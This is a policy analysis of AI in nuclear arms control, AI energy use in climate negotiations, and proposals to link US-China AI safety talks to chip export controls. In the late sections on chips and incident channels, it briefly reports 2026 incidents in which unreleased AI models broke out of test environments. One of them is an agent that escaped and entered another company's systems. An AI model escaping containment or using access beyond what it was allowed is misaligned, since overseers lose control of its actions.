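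Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two governments negotiated a replacement. Trump turned him down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The two largest nuclear arsenals had no agreed limits for the first time in more than half a century.

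This is the hostage problem within nuclear arms control, because Washington would not agree to limits with Russia until China joined the talks. The administration had reason to wait, since a treaty with Russia alone would restrict American forces while China's kept growing, and the United States might one day have to deter both countries at once. But refusing Putin's offer did not bring China into negotiations. In December 2026 the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for nuclear disarmament, found that Washington was still not negotiating limits with either country.

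The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered another possible forum. Its members held a regular review conference in New York in the spring of 2026, a few months after the General Assembly had asked meetings of treaty members to work on human control. But review conferences adopt their conclusions by consensus, so a dispute over one subject can block agreement on everything else. The 2015 conference failed over plans for a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked the 2022 document over its references to a Ukrainian nuclear power station that Russian troops had seized. A clause on AI could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The 2026 conference also did not lead to negotiations on nuclear limits among the three largest powers.

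### Why China refuses nuclear limits

China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Chinese officials have long argued that the two larger powers should make deep cuts first. In 2020 the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department said China would gladly join talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level.

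Secrecy matters to China as well. A country with few weapons may rely on hiding their locations from its enemies, and inspectors would need some of that information to count the weapons. China also has a reason to wait, because its arsenal is growing and it could expect a better deal later if the United States and Russia do not build more weapons in the meantime.

Warhead limits for the United States, Russia and China are hard to set even in principle. A freeze at current levels would leave China permanently behind. An equal cap for all three could let China build thousands of warheads or require the other two to destroy most of theirs. If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wanted as many as the United States, both could be satisfied only if China had none. Averre (2026) similarly describes three contradictory sets of goals in *Trump's Nuclear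 Deal has a Three-Body Problem*.

Trump has been more hopeful. He said he received "a very positive response" when he raised a three-way cap on warheads with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, though he acknowledged that nobody had committed to anything. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit, as Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) points out.

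### Whether AI could break the impasse

The United States and China could discuss AI without China revealing how many weapons it has. Chatham House suggested before the May summit that one or both governments might explain how new military technologies affect their fears of nuclear escalation, and noted that Washington was reportedly willing to talk about AI. China might say, for example, that it is building more launchers because it expects AI to find its existing ones. That would at least help Washington judge whether American restraint could slow the Chinese build-up.

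But such a discussion would not remove China's main objection, the gap between the arsenals. AI could even strengthen that objection. If Chinese planners think their hidden missiles are becoming easier to find, they have more reason to add missiles and less reason to tell inspectors where they are. To change their calculation, the United States would have to offer limits on tracking or missile defence that China could verify, and nobody has yet shown how China could verify limits on software.

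The effect on AI talks would probably be worse. The two governments have made modest progress on AI while making none on nuclear numbers. They issued the Lima statement while arms control talks were suspended, and they agreed on the incident channel in September 2026 without any Chinese promise on warheads. If Washington had insisted on settling both issues together, it would probably have no agreement on either. A narrow rule for AI in command systems can also apply equally to 600 warheads and to 5,000, so the governments don't have to agree on the size of their arsenals to adopt one.

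Adding AI to nuclear talks could help if the US and China already wanted a nuclear agreement and needed one more item to balance it, but that is not the situation in 2026. The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026) reports that experts in March saw little chance of China joining such an agreement in the short term.

### The three-way meeting in Shenzhen

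Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting between the leaders of the three countries. The 80-minute talks produced a four-point declaration that does not mention AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). In the last point, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other points covered United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

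The leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no negotiations on reducing arsenals. Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The same three countries, with Britain and France, had already endorsed the sentence on nuclear war in January 2022, when they also stated the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The five countries have held regular talks on nuclear matters for more than 15 years without agreeing on any reductions.

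In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin's First Trilateral* (2026), the council's president, Michael Froman, thought that appearances had mattered more than substance at the meeting. China did promise a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks, though not on the number of nuclear weapons. Wang Yi said that officials would continue to coordinate, so a first meeting of experts would be an early sign that the promise was serious.

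The leaders' declaration did not include a sentence on human control, although the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, had proposed one the day before. Its absence might reflect Russian resistance, Trump's dislike of international rules on AI or hurried drafting. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) reports that Trump had told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that he would block any "globalist regulation" of AI. But he also discussed AI guardrails with Xi alone, and his Treasury secretary later described an understanding between them on human involvement in military decisions. Trump and Xi said more about AI in that meeting than in the declaration they wrote with Russia.

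The promised dialogue could still take up AI, since machine errors in command systems are a nuclear risk. Russia would be the most important addition. In its 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly took note of statements on human control by the United States, China, Britain and France, but it had no similar statement to cite from Russia, the fifth nuclear power that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

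### Whether the Lima statement can support more

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), argues that both governments already thought human control was a good idea and negotiated only when and how to announce it, so neither accepted it in Lima as a concession to the other. On this reading, the Lima statement is a model for parallel restraint, in which each government does what it considers sensible and tells the other, but it offers little support for a treaty in which each gives something up.

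The record mostly fits this reading. The United States had made the promise two years earlier, and Chinese leaders, who keep tight political control of their nuclear forces, had no obvious wish to let a machine run them. China's delay is harder to explain, because if Beijing was giving up nothing, it could have made the promise when Washington first asked. Perhaps Chinese officials needed time to study the wording, or perhaps they were saving an easy concession for a useful moment. The second explanation would mean that a government can bargain even with a promise it already means to keep.

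Others see Lima as a start. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that was a runner-up in a contest that year, argues that shared vulnerability could support further agreements. It proposes a channel through which officials would tell each other about incidents involving AI in command systems, and calls the channel self-enforcing because both countries are in danger. That is too optimistic, since a government whose warning system had failed might hesitate to tell a rival that it temporarily could not detect an attack. But Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971 to notify each other of accidents that might start a nuclear war, so this obstacle can be overcome.

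The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes regular "fail-safe" reviews, in which each country examines its own nuclear systems for faults, including those that AI might introduce. A country could benefit from its own review even if the others did nothing, and it would not have to reveal secrets to them. The Initiative also wants a senior-level channel on AI and nuclear risk, and an agreement between the United States and China to notify each other before ballistic missile tests, as each already does with Russia.

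These proposals are compatible with the Brookings reading because the governments already have reason to want most of what is proposed. The disagreement would matter if negotiators tried to restrict AI in targeting or the tracking of hidden forces, which would require a government to give up a military advantage. Lima provides no evidence that either country would accept that. A more modest test would be to extend the promise beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons, so that it also covers the information on which leaders base that decision. The United States already accepts that wording. China declined it in Seoul, and its agreement now would be the first clear sign that Lima had led to something more.

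## AI energy use in climate negotiations

Governments have also begun to discuss AI in the United Nations climate negotiations, where their main concern is the electricity that data centres use. Nearly 200 countries take part, and some could trade clean power or money for access to AI. But the United States, which has the most data centres, has left the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty.

### Electricity and emissions

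Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity worldwide in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental research body. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3 per cent of world electricity demand. Total use by data centres grew by 17 per cent in 2025, while use by those built mainly for AI grew by 50 per cent.

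AI's share of the total is less certain, because companies publish little about it. Earlier IEA figures suggest AI servers used about 15 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2024. Last year's growth would have raised that to about 19 per cent. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their use by 2030 while the total doubles, which would make their share about 29 per cent. Other estimates go as high as 50 per cent, partly because ordinary data centres also run AI.

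The IEA expects emissions from data centres' electricity use to double to around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 2 per cent of the electricity sector's total. A year earlier it had expected them to rise from 180 million to 300 million tonnes, as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported, or to about 500 million if AI spread unusually fast. The scenarios in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* put data centres' electricity use in 2035 at about 700 to 1,700 TWh, depending on efficiency, demand for AI and delays in building power supplies. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than answering a simple text question.

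### How the Paris Agreement counts data centres

Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target and reports the emissions produced within its borders. Emissions from electricity therefore count towards the total of the country where the power station is. If a Chinese company rents a data centre in Malaysia that runs on Malaysian gas power, Malaysia reports the emissions. Neither China nor the American company that designed the chips has to report them.

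No rule singles out data centres. National reports count emissions from their grid electricity under power generation, along with those from all other users' electricity. If a data centre burns gas on its own site, the emissions normally appear with those of shops and offices. These on-site emissions may become important, because the IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation by 2030, mostly in the United States.

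A government can let its data centres grow and still meet its target by cutting emissions elsewhere. If it misses the target, the agreement provides no penalty.

The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026. That month, President Trump announced that the United States would also leave the 1992 climate convention, under which the agreement was made. The United States, Europe and China together use about 85 per cent of the world's data-centre electricity. The United States, which now has no Paris target, uses about 45 per cent. A later president could rejoin the agreement within weeks.

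### What has reached the agenda

Nearly all the text on AI's energy use from the annual climate conferences, known as COPs, has been in voluntary declarations rather than formal decisions. The host country can publish a declaration for governments and companies to sign if they choose. All participating governments negotiate the formal decisions and adopt them by consensus.

| Text | Status | Main content on AI |
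|---|---|---|
| COP28 decisions, Dubai, 2023 | Negotiated | Using AI as a tool for climate action |
| COP29 Declaration on Green Digital Action, Baku, 2024 | Voluntary | Cutting the digital sector's emissions and using digital tools for climate |
| Belém Technology Implementation Programme, COP30, 2025 | Negotiated | Support for climate technology in general |
| AI Climate Institute, COP30, 2025 | Voluntary | Training people in developing countries to use AI |
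| Antalya AI Pledge, COP31, 2026 | Voluntary | Clean power, reporting, and access to computing |

The Belém programme will run for nine years, according to C2ES, an American climate think tank. It could eventually pay for some uses of AI, but it does not limit data centres' energy use. The UN Environment Assembly, which is separate from the climate treaties, adopted a non-binding resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI in 2025.

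In September 2026, Türkiye said AI's energy use would be a priority at COP31, which it hosted that November. Signatories of COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* promise to power AI more cleanly, buy and manage it responsibly, support environmental reporting, and help developing countries get computing power and finance, but affirm that these aims "create no new obligations". Governments can also select further commitments in an annex, such as asking AI providers to disclose their energy use. Signatories are to review their progress at each COP until 2030.

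The COP31 AI pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch on 16 November, but only nine came from countries. South Korea was the only large user of AI among those countries, and Alibaba was the only big technology company to sign, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). About 80 countries joined a different voluntary target at the same conference, to meet 35 per cent of final energy demand with electricity by 2035. Since governments were evidently willing to sign side declarations, most probably stayed out of the AI pledge because they had limited interest in it or too little time to consider it.

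In the formal negotiations, the presidency's proposed "Antalya pact", which would have summed up the conference, failed on the last day. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union and write that many developing countries would have accepted the text. But Eco-Business' *COP31 falls short, and not just on fossil fuels* reports that around 90 countries rejected it, including the bloc of least developed countries, so European pressure cannot fully explain the failure.

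AI was not a separate item in the formal talks. Governments adopted seven decisions on technology. The most important settled who would host a centre that helps developing countries obtain climate technology.

### Energy pledges at AI summits

Governments have also discussed energy at international AI summits. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 governments, including China's and India's, signed a statement calling for AI that is sustainable for people and the planet, but the United States and Britain did not sign. France and two UN agencies also started a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, which 11 countries and 37 technology companies joined at its launch.

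The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 had wider support, including from the United States and China. It stressed the need for energy-efficient AI and took note of voluntary principles. The United States may have found this easier to accept because efficiency also saves companies money and the declaration set no limit on emissions. Neither summit produced a verifiable energy commitment from governments.

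### Clean power in exchange for chips or finance

The United States could require foreign buyers of its AI chips to use clean power or meet an efficiency standard. The Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule included a version of this requirement. Many buyers could afford it. If a one-gigawatt data centre costs $40 billion to build and equip, and clean power costs an extra $20 per megawatt-hour, running the centre at full load would cost about $175 million more each year, less than half of 1 per cent of the initial cost. A government that badly wanted the chips would probably agree, provided it could build the clean power capacity in time.

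The United States is the obstacle to making clean power a condition of chip sales. The Trump administration places little value on lower emissions and wants American chips to dominate foreign markets. A clean-power rule could also bring business to Chinese exporters, because much of the world's solar and battery equipment comes from China. European governments care more about emissions, but they do not control the sale of Nvidia's chips.

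Rich countries could also help poorer ones pay for computing and clean electricity in exchange for promises to report energy use and test AI systems before using them in public services. The Antalya pledge covers both finance and reporting, but it does not make one depend on the other. The World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) welcomes the support for developing countries "if backed with real funds".

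The Montreal Protocol's fund helped countries give up harmful chemicals, whereas money for data centres would make it easier to build more AI, so donors would need to know that the testing worked. Most recipients also do not train the most advanced models. Their promises could make AI safer to use in their own countries without doing much about the systems that worry the US and Chinese governments.

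A clean-power condition would help AI safety only if the buyer also accepted a safety commitment, or if the energy reports contained useful information about AI development.

### What energy reports could reveal about training

Training a large model takes a lot of electricity, so reports that governments collect for climate purposes might also help them monitor AI development. This would be a useful form of substantive linkage, because a country could give the information without letting inspectors into its laboratories.

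A rough calculation shows what the reports could reveal. California's law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Realistic figures for a chip from 2023 are 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and 1.4 kilowatts of power, including cooling. With such chips, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh), equivalent to a steady 45 megawatts for 90 days.

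According to the IEA, a traditional data centre has a capacity of 10 to 25 megawatts, and a very large AI centre has over 100. A 10-megawatt site would need more than a year for a large training run, so a reliable energy report could show that a small site had not completed one within a few months. If newer chips did three times as much work per unit of energy, the same site would need only about 135 days, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller sites as chips improved.

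Energy reports show much less about what large sites use their power for. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year uses 876 GWh. That total would be the same whether the site trained nine such models or none, with the rest of its power used to answer users' questions, recommend videos or forecast the weather. A national total, which governments would publish under one option in the Antalya annex, shows even less.

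More frequent meter readings might help inspectors tell training from use, because demand from users tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while a training run can draw power steadily for weeks. According to the IEA, the load at AI data centres also repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, but both training and using models cause these swings. Operators are installing batteries to smooth the swings for the grid, which would also hide them from an inspector reading the meter outside. An operator could also make the readings harder to interpret by filling quiet hours with other work, dividing a training run among several sites, or generating some of its own power.

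Even a fairly good test would produce many false alarms. If 20 of 500 large data centres were breaking a limit on training, and analysts flagged 90 per cent of them but also 10 per cent of the others, they would flag 18 violators and 48 innocent sites. A flag could justify asking questions or requesting a visit, but it would be a poor basis for cancelling a trade agreement.

Governments can already learn something about the size of AI data centres without anyone's cooperation. The IEA uses satellites to track their construction and found that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months. Energy reports would be most useful if analysts compared them with satellite images and chip sales. If a country imported 100,000 chips that together should use about 1.2 TWh a year but reported only 0.6 TWh, half the chips might be idle, unreported or in another country. The discrepancy could show where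 to look for smuggled chips, but not what anyone had trained.

This second use could make climate reporting harder to obtain. A government that would publish energy data to help plan its grid might refuse to do so if Washington used the data to enforce export controls. The Antalya pledge already leaves disclosure subject to national law. The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, but exempts those that serve only defence or civil protection. It publishes the results only in aggregate. Similar exemptions in a global agreement would leave out some of the sites that rivals most want to know about.

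Negotiators could reduce this problem by making energy reporting an explicit requirement of an AI agreement, with rules on who may see the reports. The data would still be useful for climate policy, and governments could not later complain that others had misused data provided for another purpose. But the governments with the most advanced AI would have to consent to such an agreement, and the climate conferences have not obtained their consent.

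### Whether climate talks are the right place

The climate convention's members never agreed on a voting rule, so they adopt decisions by consensus. A formal text on AI could therefore fail because of a dispute over fossil fuels, as the Antalya pact did. At COP31 governments also failed to agree on several technical subjects, including the features of national climate targets, and three of these moved automatically to the next conference's agenda. These disputes did not block the AI pledge, which was outside the negotiations. This is an argument for compartmentalization, although countries left the pledge alone partly because it required nothing of them.

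Disputes over finance would be a particular danger. Developing countries left Antalya without a decision on a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change. If rich countries offered money for AI data centres, some developing countries might suspect them of relabelling climate aid to help technology companies. They could hold up an AI text until they received money for flood defences, and would have a reasonable case for doing so.

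A bilateral arrangement between the United States and China would need fewer signatures, but China suspended climate talks with the United States in 2022 over Taiwan. If the two countries shared AI energy reports through those talks, a similar dispute could interrupt the reporting too.

A focus on emissions could also draw attention away from other dangers of AI. A data centre that runs entirely on wind power can still train a model that helps someone build a weapon. The four main actions in the Antalya pledge do not include testing models for such dangers, so a company could carry out all of them while neglecting safety. The World Resources Institute wants stronger rules on energy, water and local consultation, which would correct other weaknesses in the pledge but would not add safety testing.

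The first AI summit, held in Britain in 2023, concentrated on the dangers of advanced AI, while the later summits in Paris and New Delhi gave more time to economic benefits, access and sustainability. Concern about energy use was probably a small cause of this change, since governments had also become keener to attract AI investment. Discussing AI's energy use at climate conferences may displace even less safety work, because most negotiators come from environment ministries and few would otherwise work on dangerous models. The greater risk is that a government signs an energy pledge and presents it at home as proof that it has dealt with AI.

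## Proposals to link AI safety to other issues or keep it apart

The climate pledges on AI require very little of the United States and China. Analysts who want firmer commitments from those two governments mostly debate export controls on chips. Some would tighten the controls until China has a reason to negotiate. Others would relax them in return for safety promises, and others would keep them out of safety talks.

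### Pressure before an agreement

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that an effective agreement is out of reach while China expects to catch up with the United States and does not fear reprisal for breaking its word. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, wrote it just before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He wants Washington to close every gap in its chip controls, which he thinks could stretch the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that Beijing would then accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI, and would comply because the United States could use its superior models to detect cheating. In the meantime, he thinks the two governments could hold a dialogue, but only about safety.

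McGuire does not say what China could do to have the controls lifted. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), proposes something closer to a bargain. Salib and Goldstein think China will never accept pacing, an agreed slowdown of the most advanced AI development, if it leaves China permanently in second place. They propose that Washington threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat works only if Washington would hold back once China agreed. In 1973, by contrast, Senator Jackson asked for more after Moscow stopped collecting its emigration tax.

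McGuire's plan needs two premises. One is that controls can keep widening the gap. Researchers at Rhodium Group, a consultancy, tested this by estimating how much more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms can use. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, gives these ratios for 2030:

| China's own chip production | Washington sells China access | Washington enforces strict controls |
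|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Grows quickly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls matter a great deal only if Chinese chipmakers struggle, and the controls may help those chipmakers succeed. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that the controls only speed up Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency.

There is only weak evidence for the other premise, that a wider gap would make Beijing readier to negotiate. McGuire points out that Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement and a nuclear test ban within nine months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but he credits the shock of the crisis, not American superiority. The Soviet Union accepted a freeze on offensive missiles only in 1972, after overtaking the United States in the number of intercontinental missiles. McGuire also cites China's refusal to limit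 its nuclear weapons as a sign of bad faith. China's stated reason is that its arsenal is far smaller than America's and Russia's, so a wider gap in AI might well lead it to refuse limits there too.

The essay in China Focus applies a test from the political scientist William Norris, under which economic pressure works when the target needs the trade more than the sender does, cannot buy the goods elsewhere, and can accept the sender's demand. The essay finds that a decade of American tariffs and export controls on China met none of these conditions. A demand that China accept lasting second place in AI would also fail the third condition, but a demand for incident reports might meet it.

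### Chips for safety

In the most direct exchange, the United States would ease its chip controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says Washington should reject any such deal and calls a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. McGuire lists looser controls as one of three possible policies but dismisses the option as a gamble on China's goodwill.

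The idea has had more support when applied to other countries. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes a "strategy of leverage" aimed mainly at states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe have argued for using chip licences to spread safety and security rules. To get chips, a country might have to report AI incidents, protect trained models from theft and make data centres identify their customers. O'Keefe wants to limit the conditions to catastrophic risks. Others would ask for much more, including UN votes, military bases and promises to cut emissions.

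Winter-Levy warns that Washington could misjudge its leverage, either giving away a strategic technology by asking for too little or asking for so much that the buyer turns to China. Bargaining also takes time. Microsoft complained about the long wait for licences for its Emirati partnership, and Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Chinese officials cited the delay as proof that the United States was unreliable.

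All of this assumes that the buyer wants the chips, which is doubtful for China. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) describes the decision to sell advanced chips as a concession that won little from a country that did not want them. MacCarthy thinks Chinese authorities would rather have weaker chips for a while than depend on the United States permanently. But McGuire notes that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called export controls the biggest constraint on their AI. Both claims can be true if the companies want the chips, while the leaders want the controls lifted but don't want to rely on American suppliers. In that case, chipmaking machines would appeal to Beijing more than chips. They would also be a worse concession for Washington, which could not take back what Chinese engineers learned from using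 them.

The administration has been selling chip licences for money. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, argues that such deals are displacing American policy on technology competition. They also leave Washington with less to offer later in return for safety commitments.

Market access could replace chips as what is offered in return for safety testing. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that independent auditors test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and certify those that pass. American websites and cloud services could then host certified Chinese models, and China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. Both sides have something to lose without such a scheme. Many American companies use free Chinese models, which Washington is moving towards restricting,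 and China has begun telling its users to avoid models from the American company Anthropic.

This exchange rewards safety directly because a developer gets into the market by passing the test. However, it covers only models that companies release. In several of the 2026 incidents that alarmed the industry, Salib recounts, unreleased models broke out of their test environments.

### Keeping safety talks apart

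Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that safety talks should be kept separate from economic competition, writing that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". She wants each government to learn what the other fears about AI and how it is responding, so that neither uses suspicion as an excuse to race. She also wants experts to meet informally more often; they have held about a dozen such meetings since 2023.

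MacCarthy and Schonander go further and propose technical exchanges instead of a negotiation. Officials and engineers would compare methods for testing models and keeping them under control, without either side making concessions. Export controls would stay off the agenda, as would Chinese access to the most capable American models, which would be politically toxic in Washington. The two also say Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, for example by pressing Chinese companies to stop releasing free models when it puts no such limit on American companies.

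McGuire also wants export controls kept out of the dialogue, but his aim is to keep Beijing from bargaining them down while Washington tightens them. MacCarthy and Schonander want to stop the dispute over controls from disrupting the exchange of methods. The two positions would produce the same agenda for the dialogue but very different relations between the two countries outside it.

The case for separation assumes that each government will act on safety for its own benefit once it understands the danger. This assumption is plausible for testing. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab ran its own tests for extreme risks, and that a co-founder of Anthropic found the results similar to his company's. The assumption is much less plausible for slowing down, because a government that acts alone may lose ground to its rival. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this limit and do not expect their talks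 to produce a treaty.

Even if AI safety talks are kept apart from other issues, they may still serve one side's strategic interests. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argue safety talks would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. This argument is a good way to win over sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it may make them wary of the talks.

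The scandal that forced out Nvidia's chief executive in November was a small test of these predictions. Thorbecke wrote that it had ended what little hope there was for cooperation on AI safety. MacCarthy expected the dialogue to survive, and a week later the two presidents were discussing guardrails in Shenzhen.

### Chinese objections

When China's foreign ministry confirmed the AI dialogue with the United States in May, its spokesman said the two countries should promote AI's development as well as improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). If the dialogue covers development, it also covers restrictions on chips. The Chinese delegation in Geneva may therefore have thought it was keeping to the agenda when the Americans thought it was changing the subject.

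Their main fear is that safety will become another reason to contain China. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned of this before the September talks. In July Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". American AI companies proposed a slowdown in September. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes the industry analyst Ma Jihua dismissing the proposal. In his view the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

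American proposals give some grounds for this fear. Qi points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and for tighter chip controls on China in the same letter. McGuire pairs safety talks with "maximum pressure". Neither speaks for the American government, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask how an agreed slowdown would differ from a permanent American lead.

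Some Chinese experts are even warier because of what happened to the Soviet Union. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall describes telling a Chinese counterpart how Washington and Moscow had slowly built nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". McGuire attributes a similar view to leading Chinese military strategists. Better terms would not persuade someone who thinks arms control helped destroy the Soviet Union.

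Academics at Tsinghua University in Beijing make more modest proposals. Xiao Qian's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) does not make the dialogue depend on lifting export controls. Xiao suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting, and concedes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda of its own. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao names verification and lack of trust as obstacles to work on AI and nuclear weapons, and would start with less sensitive subjects.

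Washington did not follow this advice in November. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), but the Shenzhen discussion of AI went ahead.

### Risk, verification, withdrawal and vetoes

The table puts the same four questions to each proposal.

| Proposal | Could it add to the danger? | Can the other side check the promise? | Can Washington reverse its part? | Who could block it in Washington? |
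|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Yes, if it speeds up a race | Not yet, for limits on development | Yes, unless Congress makes the controls law | The president, chip companies |
| Chips for safety | Yes: more chips mean stronger models | Chip deliveries far better than safety work | Future sales only | Congress |
| Market access for certified models | Somewhat, through wider use of models that pass weak tests | Yes for released models, no for internal ones | Partly: users keep downloaded copies | Supporters of a ban on Chinese models |
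| Separate talks | Slightly, if experts reveal too much | There is little to check | Yes, by ending the talks | The president |

Verification is a problem for every proposal that involves real restraint. McGuire writes that any agreement reached now would be impossible to verify, but his own plan relies on American AI becoming good enough to catch violations. That may happen, though nobody has shown that it will. Leicht and Singer (2026) also find that the science of verification is at an early stage. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, they report that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have called for tools that would make a slowdown possible.

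Concessions can be hard to withdraw even when the law allows it. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that during 2025 the administration held back new export controls and sanctions in response to Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the trade truce. A president who had allowed chip sales to China in return for safety promises would feel the same pressure to overlook a broken promise.

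Congress is the most likely obstacle to an exchange. MacCarthy reports that in mid-November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included three measures on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would make companies track where their chips go, and the MATCH Act would push allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. Leaders of both parties in the House appeared to support tighter controls.

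Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely muddle along without committing fully to either deals or strict controls, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology advisers in the White House. China would then keep working towards self-reliance, and Washington would have neither a bargain nor the lead that McGuire wants.

### Designs in between

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, favours parallel action of the kind MacCarthy and Schonander see in the Lima statement. Neither government's actions are formally conditional on the other's, so neither can accuse the other of breaking a deal. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with "selective sharing". The governments would first discuss a few incidents, perhaps only those already public, and share more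 as they gained confidence. This is close to what they are doing now. It could improve testing, but it gives a reluctant government no new reason to restrain its developers.

A protected incident channel would be a small addition. Xiao proposes emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis system. A 2026 incident shows how such a channel could be useful. An OpenAI agent escaped during testing and got into systems at the American company Hugging Face, and defenders contained it partly with a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

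Even if both sides promised not to suspend the channel, one might not answer, but weekly test messages would at least expose a failure to reply. The two sides would also need a rule limiting how they use what they learn. A Chinese developer that reported an accident might reveal that it had trained the model on smuggled chips. If Washington used the report to punish the company, others would stop reporting. American enforcement agencies would dislike such a rule, so it might have to cover only the details needed to deal with an emergency.

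Staged exchanges would suit more demanding commitments. Suppose Washington licensed 120,000 chips a year in return for safety tests and released 10,000 a month. If China openly stopped testing, it would keep at most 10,000 chips without having done the tests in return. If it cheated secretly for six months, it would keep 60,000. Staging therefore limits the loss from open defiance much better than the loss from secret cheating, and it does nothing about models that China has already trained. It would work best with promises that inspectors can check quickly, such as declaring large data centres.

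Negotiators could also borrow the survival clause from commercial contracts, where a duty of confidentiality often outlasts the deal. An agreement covering tariffs and AI could require safety duties such as incident reporting to continue even if the tariff terms end, while still allowing a serious safety breach to end the trade benefits. This would reduce the risk that a trade dispute disrupts safety cooperation, and would keep the trade penalty available for as long as the tariff terms last.

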